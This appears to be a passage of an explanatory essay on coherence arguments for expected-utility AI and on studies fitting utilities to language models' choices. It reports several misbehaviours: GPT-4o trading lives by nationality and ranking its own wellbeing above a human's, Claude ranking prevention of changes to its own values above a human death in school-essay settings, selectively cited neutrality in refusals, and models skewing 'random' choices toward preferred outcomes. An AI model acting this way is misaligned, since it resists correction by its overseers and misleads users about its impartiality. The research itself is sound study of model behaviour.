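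If that is correct, designers have good reason to build machines that violate completeness and continuity, but the violations would also need to last as the machines become more capable. Petersen's results remove one reason to expect a machine to abandon its gaps, but training might still eliminate them for some other reason.

### What consistency costs

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, points out that a machine might not be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser even if violating any of the axioms exposed it to a money pump. Changing would protect an exploitable machine from some losses, but the change itself may cause larger ones.

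Bales first gives the case for expecting capable machines to avoid exploitation. Developers work hard to make their systems competent, abandon the less capable ones, and will probably use AI to improve AI. If paying for trades that leave a system where it started makes it less competent, this effort should make such behavior less common. Bales thinks the argument has some force, but he doubts that the effort would remove every weakness.

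Companies also face strong pressure to decide well, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board of three is considering plans X, Y and Z. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob, X, Y, Z; and Carol, Y, Z, X. Each director's ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. A dealer could in principle pump the board as he pumped the traveller, yet companies still vote. Presumably such dealers are rare, or voting has advantages that make up for the risk.

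Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while people violate them in various ways. Bales acknowledges that this evidence is only suggestive. An agent that notices finer differences between outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent.

Immunity to money pumps is also of limited use. Running a pump requires knowing the machine's preferences and being able to supply the goods. If a machine has circular preferences involving a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Most exploitation works by other means, such as fraud, military threats, or trading against people who know less. An agent that obeyed all four axioms would be just as exposed to these. A developer might therefore do better to teach a machine about the stock market than to make its preferences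 obey the axioms.

Machines also have limited computing power. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture, in which an agent updates its beliefs exactly and finds the best of exponentially many courses of action. A machine can do less computation by describing the world more coarsely, but it then misses details that may matter.

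A machine might also have its own reasons to keep an inconsistency in its preferences. Suppose the traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis is designing its successor. It could break the cycle by making the successor prefer Memphis to Chicago, but the successor would then pay to go from Chicago to Memphis, which the traveller considers the worse of the two.

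Yudkowsky anticipated that a machine far more capable than us might still make circular choices because avoiding them was too hard to compute. But the circles would be too complicated for us to notice, so the machine would look consistent. Bales offers a similar fallback, in which a machine approximates an expected-utility maximiser in the situations it is most likely to meet, and especially where people are likely to exploit it. This is much more plausible than full obedience to the axioms, but it gives us little assurance about how the machine would behave in unfamiliar situations, which are often the ones we most want to predict.

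### A push of unknown strength

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace for the research group AI Impacts, defends only the claim that there is some pressure towards the axioms. This pressure changes a machine only if the machine can detect the inconsistency in its preferences, the likely loss is large enough to deserve attention, and the machine can alter its own preferences. Detecting the inconsistency may be hard if it involves all of the machine's preferences together.

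Finally, the machine must treat the loss as a reason to change, and it might not. The traveller regarded each of its three moves as an improvement. It could conclude that returning to Memphis three cents poorer was an improvement too, and keep going. AI Impacts says that, for all we know, the pressure is often too weak to make a difference. The machine's developers might fix the inconsistency themselves, but they would mostly be trying to make the machine want what they want, and greater consistency could be a by-product.

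If the pressure has an effect, AI Impacts expects a machine to end up wanting roughly what it wanted before, with fewer conflicts. Suppose it is at first indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It is more likely to settle on valuing the red ball at twelve blue ones than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades. A machine with conflicting goals also wastes effort, like a company that rotates among three chief executives with different priorities and keeps abandoning projects it has just paid for. A machine that stopped working against itself in this way would pursue its goals more forcefully, which is the part of Omohundro's conclusion that worries people.

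That prediction depends on assumptions about what the machine initially wanted. If we know only that it maximises some utility function, we can't predict anything, because Shah's construction provides one for any behaviour. Bales therefore rejects informativeness as it stands. He thinks we can rescue it by finding out which utility functions machines are likely to have, either by studying current training methods or by arguing that capable machines will tend to have simple ones. According to *Math for AI safety*, a theory that could predict a machine's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, but we don't have one yet.

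## Do the choices of language models fit a utility function?

Nobody can yet predict a machine's utility function from its training, but researchers can give a trained machine choices and check whether any utility function fits its answers. Most of this work uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they will answer thousands of questions about almost anything. Unlike the route planner, a language model has no utility function written by a programmer. Its developers train it to predict text, and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. If a utility function fits its choices, researchers have learned something about what that training produced.

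### From choices to numbers

Researchers usually describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. A model may answer differently when asked again, and many models favour a label or a position, so researchers ask repeatedly, in both orders, and record how often the model picks each outcome.

Suppose a model has to choose between a kayak and $10. It picks the kayak in 9 of 10 answers when the kayak is option A and in 7 of 10 when the kayak is option B, or 80% of the time overall.

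To turn this into utilities, researchers often use the Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as a noisy quantity. Every time a question comes up, the utility of outcome x is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If both variances are ½, the square root is 1. Since Φ(0.84) is about 0.80, the kayak's mean utility must be 0.84 higher than that of $10.

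Now suppose the model picks the kayak over a horse 60% of the time. That puts the horse 0.25 below the kayak and so 0.59 above $10. The fit then predicts that the model will pick the horse over $10 about 72% of the time, even though nobody has tested that pair. If the model usually picks the $10, the fit has failed. With hundreds of outcomes, a computer finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, and researchers test the fit on choices they didn't use in fitting.

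The distances on this scale come from how often the model picks each option, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's came from gambles, so a fitted utility is not automatically a vNM utility. The method also hides gaps in the model's preferences, because the model has to pick a letter even when it cannot rank the outcomes. A model that always replies "A" to some pair picks each outcome half the time across the two orders, so the fit counts it as indifferent. The grant machine that could not rank its two programmes would also count as indifferent if it picked at random.

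### Five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked language models to choose between pairs of them. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, all dating from February 2025 or earlier. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some. An algorithm fitted utilities to a first batch of answers and then chose further pairs, favouring those whose outcomes had similar utilities or had appeared in few questions.

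Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which they used as a measure of scale. Higher-scoring models had more decisive preferences, meaning that they picked the same outcome more consistently across repetitions and option orders. They treat this decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but the proxy is loose because an agent that is firmly indifferent between two outcomes satisfies the axiom and would still score badly.

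One test of transitivity estimated how often a model's preferences among three sampled outcomes formed a cycle. A model answering at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. But many of these comparisons are easy. A cycle is unlikely if one of the three outcomes is an asteroid strike, for example, so the low rate doesn't show that a model ranks similar outcomes consistently.

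The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for higher-scoring models. Fewer cycles and better predictions both suggest that larger models come closer to having a single ranking of these outcomes.

To test whether the fitted numbers work as vNM utilities, the researchers added lotteries to the list of outcomes. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1.2 and $0 has −0.4, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0.4. The model's choices between the lottery and other outcomes show how close its utility is to that figure. The average error was smaller in larger models. This was also true for events with unstated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

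A large error on this test would be hard to interpret, because an agent might obey all four axioms and still fail. The distances from its choice frequencies might be a stretched version of the distances from its gambles, much as u² was of u. A small error is more informative, since the method doesn't force the two sets of distances to agree.

A related experiment used 20 short stories, each with two starting points that could lead to a good or a bad ending. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad ending 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that having adjustable numbers was not enough alone to produce it.

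The researchers also recorded a model's internal activity while it read a description of one outcome, and trained a simple linear formula to predict the outcome's utility from that activity. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. We lacked this kind of evidence for the twitching robot. It shows that information about the ranking is present inside the model, although it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

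Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews says the strength of that finding is contested, because later stress tests found substantial incoherence.

### Ten lives for one

The study attracted most attention for its trade-offs between lives. For each country X, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of various numbers of lives,

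U(N lives in X) = a·ln N + b,

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In a similar comparison of wellbeing, it ranked its own above that of a middle-class American. When someone asks the model directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

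These ratios depend heavily on how steep the curves are. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than one American life. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln 10 is 0.46. With the variances used above, such a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time. It also picks ten American lives over one only 68% of the time. If a is 1, the same ten-to-one ratio requires a utility gap of 2.3, and both percentages rise to 99%.

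A ratio of ten can come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of lives. Even a weak response would be a troubling way to make decisions about lives, but it isn't the same as valuing one nationality ten times as much.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms separately. Their models could also answer "Indifferent".

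To test completeness, they asked each question in both orders, for instance whether the model would take $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if it called the options incomparable or its choice changed with the order. To test transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death.

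The continuity test gave models a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the certain $20 to the gamble exactly once. The independence test checked whether a model that preferred one lottery to another still did so after both were mixed with the same third lottery. In the paper's example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, and both options otherwise pay $10.

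In every model family that Tak and colleagues compared, models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer obeyed the axioms more often than models that did not. The researchers argue that using models without this step in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", because such models often fail basic requirements of rationality.

The continuity and independence questions also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction only has to calculate two averages and pick the larger, so it has a utility function much as the route planner does. Passing then shows that it can do the arithmetic and follow instructions. The printed independence question is much easier than Allais's, in which people are tempted to treat certainty as special.

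The questions about completeness and transitivity did not always state a goal, so the answers show more of the model's own tendencies. The same is true of the later experiments, where the model chose between gambles without being told what to aim for. Most of these used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. After reasoning, it almost always took the gamble if it paid more on average than the sure amount, and refused it otherwise. The utility function that fitted its choices was nearly linear in money.

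The model's choices were less consistent with Savage's theory. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. An agent that obeys Savage's axioms may do this if it considers the unknown chance lower than 50%, but it should then prefer the unknown bet when the prize is for the opposite result. An agent that prefers the known odds in both cases has no single probability for the unknown event.

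A sample of Qwen3-4B's reasoning raises a further doubt about what these answers measure. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, the model wrote that an AI cannot receive money, considered that the user might expect the larger amount, and went back and forth before concluding that it should reply "Indifferent", but then it answered $30. The answer fits a preference for money, but the reasoning reads more like an attempt to guess the purpose of the question.

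### What a finite set of answers can show

An agent with the Safety First goal would pass the continuity test. Suppose it counts $10 as a disaster. It refuses the gamble when the chance of $30 is 95% or lower and accepts it at 100%, so it switches exactly once.

Testing smaller chances of disaster doesn't solve the problem. If the agent still refuses when the chance is one in a million, its answers fit a utility function in which the gap between the certain option and the disaster is more than a million times the gap between the best outcome and the certain option. If it refuses at one in a billion, a still lower utility for the disaster fits that answer too. A researcher can always find such a function after finitely many questions, because the smallest chance tested is above zero. Andrews therefore notes that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. The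 axiom concerns chances smaller than any a researcher has tried.

Three answers are enough to reveal a cyclic preference, which violates transitivity, and two can reveal a violation of independence, provided the answers reflect the model's settled preferences and not random slips. A failed test can therefore refute the claim that a model obeys all four axioms, but passing can't fully establish it.

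Andrews suggests using theorems about finite data instead. One of them, by the economist Sidney Afriat, applies to purchases made at different prices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. On Monday apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and it buys five bananas, although five apples would have left it with $5 for more fruit. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys five apples, although five bananas would have left it with $5. No utility function that always favours more fruit fits both purchases. Afriat proved that if a set of purchases contains no conflict of this kind, even across long chains of purchases, some utility function fits them all.

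Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on an index of this kind of consistency in 2023, although the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. The theorem also covers less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because buying fruit involves no gambles.

### Reading the scores behind an answer

Calculating how often a model would pick A is faster than asking it the same question many times. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it calculates a score for every possible next token. With standard settings, a token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If "A" has a score of 3 and "B" has a score of 1, the odds are e² to 1, so the model picks A over B about 88% of the time.

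Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, interpret these scores as utilities. The mathematics is the same as in a standard economic model of noisy choice, but this would be true of any scores, so it can't show that a model has stable preferences. They recognise that showing this requires the gap between two options' scores to stay the same when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

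In June 2026, the researchers tested twelve models, all of which answered without reasoning first. The researchers could read the scores directly in the seven open models, but mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers in the five proprietary ones. Each question offered investment portfolios with a stated average return and a stated standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

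| Model | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ranks three portfolios transitively | Keeps the same odds when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |

When both labels stood for the same portfolio, most models almost always picked the same label. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and the researchers removed it from their other tests by asking each question again with the labels swapped. After this correction, every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and nearly all rankings were transitive.

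The last column is stronger evidence against the idea that the scores measure utility. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than the first two shouldn't change the odds between them, but it did in every model. A comparison scores 0.5 if the odds change by a factor of three. An interval scale needs stable gaps between the options, but only their order was fairly stable.

Some axiom names mean something different in this study than they have so far. "Completeness" means that the model replies with one of the offered labels. "Independence" means that adding an irrelevant option does not change the odds between the other options. This differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

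Buchanan and Foster also fitted the formula V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the average return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3. With a β of 0.003, a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation has a V of 7, and one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation has a V of about 4.6. With a β of 0.011, the values are −1 and about 3.6. Given the same investor, Qwen 3 (8B) would therefore recommend the first portfolio and Ministral 3 the second.

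Qwen3-4B showed almost no aversion to risk when Tak and colleagues let it reason first. The questions and the model sizes differ too much for a clean comparison, but reasoning may change which utility function fits a model as well as how closely it fits. Training can also change which function fits. Buchanan and Foster further trained a version of Llama 3.1 towards two chosen values of β, and its later choices closely matched each target.

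### Amounts of money

A stricter test is to ask models for amounts of money directly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) told models what a traveller or tenant wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. They also gave the models two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

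A model's answers about how much someone would pay for each option should agree with its answers about what price change would make the options equally attractive. Suppose a model says that someone would pay up to $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and the tickets cost $220 and $360. The first is a gain of $80 and the second a gain of $40, so the second ticket would have to be $40 cheaper to match the first. If the model says that the second ticket could cost $20 more and still match the first, its answers differ by $60 and favour different flights.

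The study used two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. They divided the questions into nine groups and looked for the set of utilities that best fitted all the average answers in each group. For five of the models, no set of utilities fitted the answers in any group within the margin that chance allows. For Qwen, this was true of four groups.

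The remaining errors were small for flights and apartments, between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price. For hotels they were between 18.9% and 44.9%, or more than $100 on rooms costing about $550. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but failed in the fewest groups, presumably because its answers varied so much that chance could explain more of the disagreement.

The clearest conflicts were between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the answers differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and in 2% to 12.5% they clearly favoured opposite offers. Answers to the second kind of question also conflicted with each other. The compensation for moving directly from one offer to another often differed from the total compensation for getting there in two steps, though the two should be equal.

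These results don't show that the models break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they spend. The axioms don't require this, and it may be false for a tenant on a tight budget. The models were also judging someone else's preferences. Still, it's hard to see how a tight budget could explain errors of $100 or more on a hotel room. People give inconsistent prices too, and the study didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than people.

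A model can thus rank options quite consistently and still give amounts that no single utility function fits. Consistent ranking is a weaker test, since a $60 disagreement in the amounts often doesn't change which option ranks higher.

### Beliefs that add up

Subjective expected utility also requires the agent's probabilities to be consistent. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is consistent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, meaning a combination of bets at those probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens. A Dutch book plays the same role for beliefs that a money pump plays for preferences.

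In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this result to test forecasts of share prices. They gave models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall in a share price, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 78.33%. Someone could buy from the model a $1 bet on a small fall and a $1 bet on a small rise for 78.33 cents in total, then sell it a $1 bet on a small move for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the share price does, leaving a profit of 3.34 cents, or about 0.011 per unit of the $3 total stake.

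This number also measures how far the probabilities are from being consistent. Raising the first two by 1.11 percentage points each and lowering the third by the same amount makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would.

Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 365,100 answers. The average guaranteed profit on the hypothetical bets ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In the worst case, some probabilities were wrong by about 20 percentage points relative to the others. The models' accuracy varied much less, although the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate.

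Most of the answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers used to find out what affects consistency. The model was less consistent when asked about two stocks or several days together. Irrelevant remarks in the question also made it less consistent, some by a large factor. A user's comment that their gut feeling was around 70% had one of the largest effects, and even a mention of a phone battery at 70% had some effect. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions.

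When the researchers asked for all fourteen probabilities in one question, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The model can evidently make its probabilities add up when it gives them together, but it gives a different set when asked for each one separately. This makes it harder to say which probabilities are the model's own, since Savage's theorem assigns an agent only one set.

An agent with consistent beliefs and consistent preferences maximizes subjective expected utility only if it also combines them correctly when it chooses. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015 that a finite set of investment choices can test for this. A researcher would give the model a budget to divide among securities that each pay out in one possible state of the world, and repeat this at different prices. The theorem can then be used to check whether a single set of probabilities and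 a single risk-averse utility function for money could explain all the purchases. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied such a test to language models, but he cites a study which found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

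## Does a fitted utility show what a language model values?

A language model could give consistent answers about what is better than what without wanting anything, because it learned from a lot of text in which people make such comparisons. It might be like a pollster who answers hundreds of questions the way she thinks a typical voter would. A utility function may fit her answers almost perfectly, but it describes what she thinks the voter prefers rather than her own preferences.

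On the behavioural reading of utility, a function that fits a model's choices is its utility. But researchers who worry about a model's values want to know what it will do in other situations. For a fitted utility to tell them that, it should meet at least three further conditions. The ranking should stay the same when the setting changes in ways unrelated to the outcomes. It should guide what the model does outside the questionnaire. And it should explain something that learned patterns of answering don't already explain. A pollster who answered a survey as she expected voters to would meet none of these conditions. Her answers would change if she thought the survey was about another country, they wouldn't predict how she votes, and her knowledge of voters would explain all of them.

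### The case for emergent values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", in contrast to the common view that models only repeat the biases of their training text. Their case rests mostly on coherence. Unrelated biases would be unlikely to produce a single ranking that also extends sensibly to gambles, and the larger models came closest to having one. This is a good argument that the answers don't come from unrelated biases, but it is weaker against the possibility that a model is like the pollster, whose answers are coherent because she has a coherent picture of somebody else.

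They also asked open questions without listing options, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the ranking does not depend on replying "A" or "B". But the model is still answering a hypothetical question, and its answer has no effect on the painting.

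Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted utilities of larger models resemble each other more closely than those of smaller ones, even when different companies built them. They suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. They accept that one could call this a bias in the training data, but argue that utilities have much more structure than ordinary biases.

The convergence of fitted utilities across models slightly weakens the case that they show what a model values, because we would also expect it if every model were reproducing the judgements in the same books and websites. It doesn't refute that case, since people get many of their values from their parents and from what they read, and the values are still theirs. Whether a ranking shows what a model values depends on what effect the ranking has in the model once it is learned.

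### The same choice in a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues tested the ranking by translating the question, rewording it, changing its capitalization and putting unrelated text in front of it, and the results held up. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that none of this changes what the model is doing when it chooses. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with the usual bare question. The models were two versions of Llama, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each could reason in the setting before answering, and together they made over 1.2 million paired decisions.

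One experiment used 50 outcomes, including nuclear war, a cure for Alzheimer's, saving 100 dogs and receiving $100. The broad order was stable across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between two settings, where 1 means an identical ranking. That is reassuring but not very surprising, because some outcomes, such as nuclear war and receiving $100, are easy to rank. The order of similar outcomes was less stable, and about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

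The exchange rates between outcomes moved much more. To make ratios of utilities meaningful, Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" at 0 in every setting, so each utility measures how much better an outcome is than no change. Suppose that saving 100 dogs and receiving $1 million have utilities of 2 and 1 under the bare question, but 2 and 0.4 in a Reddit post. Saving the dogs ranks higher in both settings, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5.

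For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Ratios typically shifted by a factor of 1.55 between any two settings. The small Llama had the steadiest ratios, at 1.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the least steady, at 3.68. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or code above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions under the bare question, in news articles or in Reddit posts.

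The factor of 2.47 may overstate the effect of the setting. The largest of five noisy estimates is always bigger than the smallest, so the factor would exceed 1 even if the setting made no difference. A ratio can also jump when one of the outcomes is barely better than no change. A second experiment, in which the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and "vibes", gives better evidence that the setting matters. For the larger Llama, changing the setting significantly altered the answers in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 3 of 30.

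It is less clear whether the setting should matter. A person with settled views might weigh money against lives differently in a school essay and a Reddit post, because she writes what suits each. The video script even requires the model to speak as the user. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects. One of their results suggests that such prediction, or something like it, plays a part, because the setting also affected answers about which country has the higher life expectancy, a question of fact. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these answers differed significantly in 6 of the 10 pairs of settings.

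This does not justify the usual method, because a model may also be guessing what the user expects when it answers the bare question. The bare question's rankings differed from the rest more than those of any other setting except Reddit, so there is no obvious reason to treat answers to it as the model's real ones. GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life came from bare questions.

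For its Claude 4 report, Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of tasks and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to score chess players. According to the forum post *do llms have stable preferences*, it fixed the rating of opting out at 0, so a positive rating means the model would rather do the task than do nothing. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview found, according to Trhlik and colleagues, that such choices shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, although that test covered only a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

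### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model values an outcome, we might expect it to try harder when the outcome depends on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among four kinds of outcome: lives saved in various countries, lives saved in various religious groups, animals saved, and political policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. Some preferences were disturbing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that the models rated atheists and Muslims much more valuable than Christians.

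Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote entries in pairs, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models compared the entries in each pair without knowing which was which.

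| Entry written with | Compared with an entry written with | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A direct request for effort | The same instructions without the request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. A small effect is possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for effort. A larger gap between the two utilities made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason first, which Zhou and Ackerman tried on the essays.

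People don't always work harder for outcomes they prefer. A translator may care much more about a children's hospital than about a golf club and still translate equally well for both. Even a perfect utility maximiser might show no difference. Suppose extra care in writing raises a model's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and winning is worth U more to the model than losing. Extra care then adds 0.2U to its expected utility. If taking care doesn't itself lower the model's utility, the model should take care whenever U is above zero, and so write equally well whether U is 10 or 1. Its effort should differ only if taking care does lower its utility. If the reduction is 1 unit, for example, the model should take care when U is 10 (0.2 × 10 = 2) but not when U is 1 (0.2 × 1 = 0.2).

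Comparing high- and low-utility outcomes therefore can't settle the matter alone. But a model that gives up nothing by taking care should at least write better for a good outcome than for no outcome. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of this, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 human lives. The models weren't already doing their best, since they wrote better when directly asked to.

Some doubt remains. The request for effort made the essays about 17 words longer on average and the failure reports about 66, and led the models to use rarer words in both. A model might want to win without realising that the judges would like longer writing with rarer words. It might also not believe in the sponsor. The result for harmful outcomes counts against this second explanation, because the stated outcome did affect the work in that case. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful outcomes that developers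 had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to the harmful words rather than to any prospect of harm.

The comparison with people depends on whether a fitted utility is supposed to resemble a broad trait or a specific intention. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that even in humans, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, whereas an intention to do a particular thing predicts it much better. A ranking of animals by how much the model would like to save them is very different from an intention to write a better essay. The null result therefore undermines the inference from a coherent ranking to a motive that will show up in a model's work, though it doesn't show that the models value nothing.

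### When the answer decides who benefits

A model's ranking of options can affect its advice without making it try harder. For example, the ranking can affect which charity the model recommends when a user asks where to donate. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked five unnamed models from two companies for their preferences among 72 potential donation recipients, then gave the same models other tasks in separate conversations.

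Donation advice followed the preferences closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. These correlations are less impressive because asking "Which of these should I donate to?" is nearly the same as asking "Which of these do you prefer?" The instructions also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences.

The refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused to give advice more often when it involved recipients they had ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. For three of the models, 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least preferred recipients cited neutrality, compared with 1% to 2% of those involving the most preferred. A user could not know that the model's neutrality depended on the charity. A model may have learned to be wary of controversial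 groups, which could both lower their ranking and raise the refusal rate without dislike causing the refusals.

Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models scored less than one percentage point higher for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. They found no effect on harder tasks involving web searches and computer security, but they used only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect. They suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may override the preferences when a user needs help, or the preferences may be learned associations that never had much influence on behaviour.

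In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found stronger effects in tasks where the user hadn't asked for the model's preferences and plainly didn't want them. They had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a new conversation to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 was much more likely to pick activities it had rated highly (a correlation of 0.82). When the researchers gave it a clock as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which activity that time would select. Claude Opus 4.7, which had rated climbing a mountain well above a nightclub, did the same. It used one rule when that rule selected the mountain, but switched to another when the first would have selected the nightclub.

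In another task, the user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet. An estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. A model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's estimates favored it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6's about 58%.

A difference between the tasks may explain why these results look inconsistent with Zhou and Ackerman's. The estimate of giraffe spots decides where the money goes, so the question is a disguised choice between two outcomes, whereas an essay only affects the chance of winning a prize. Models may well apply their rankings when they can choose the outcome but not when they can only work towards it.

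One of Betley and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation less well. They told models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all kept trying longer for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.42, so effort did track preference. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and it covered few recipients. They excluded refusals, but a model might also give up early because a recipient seems suspicious rather than because it likes that recipient less.

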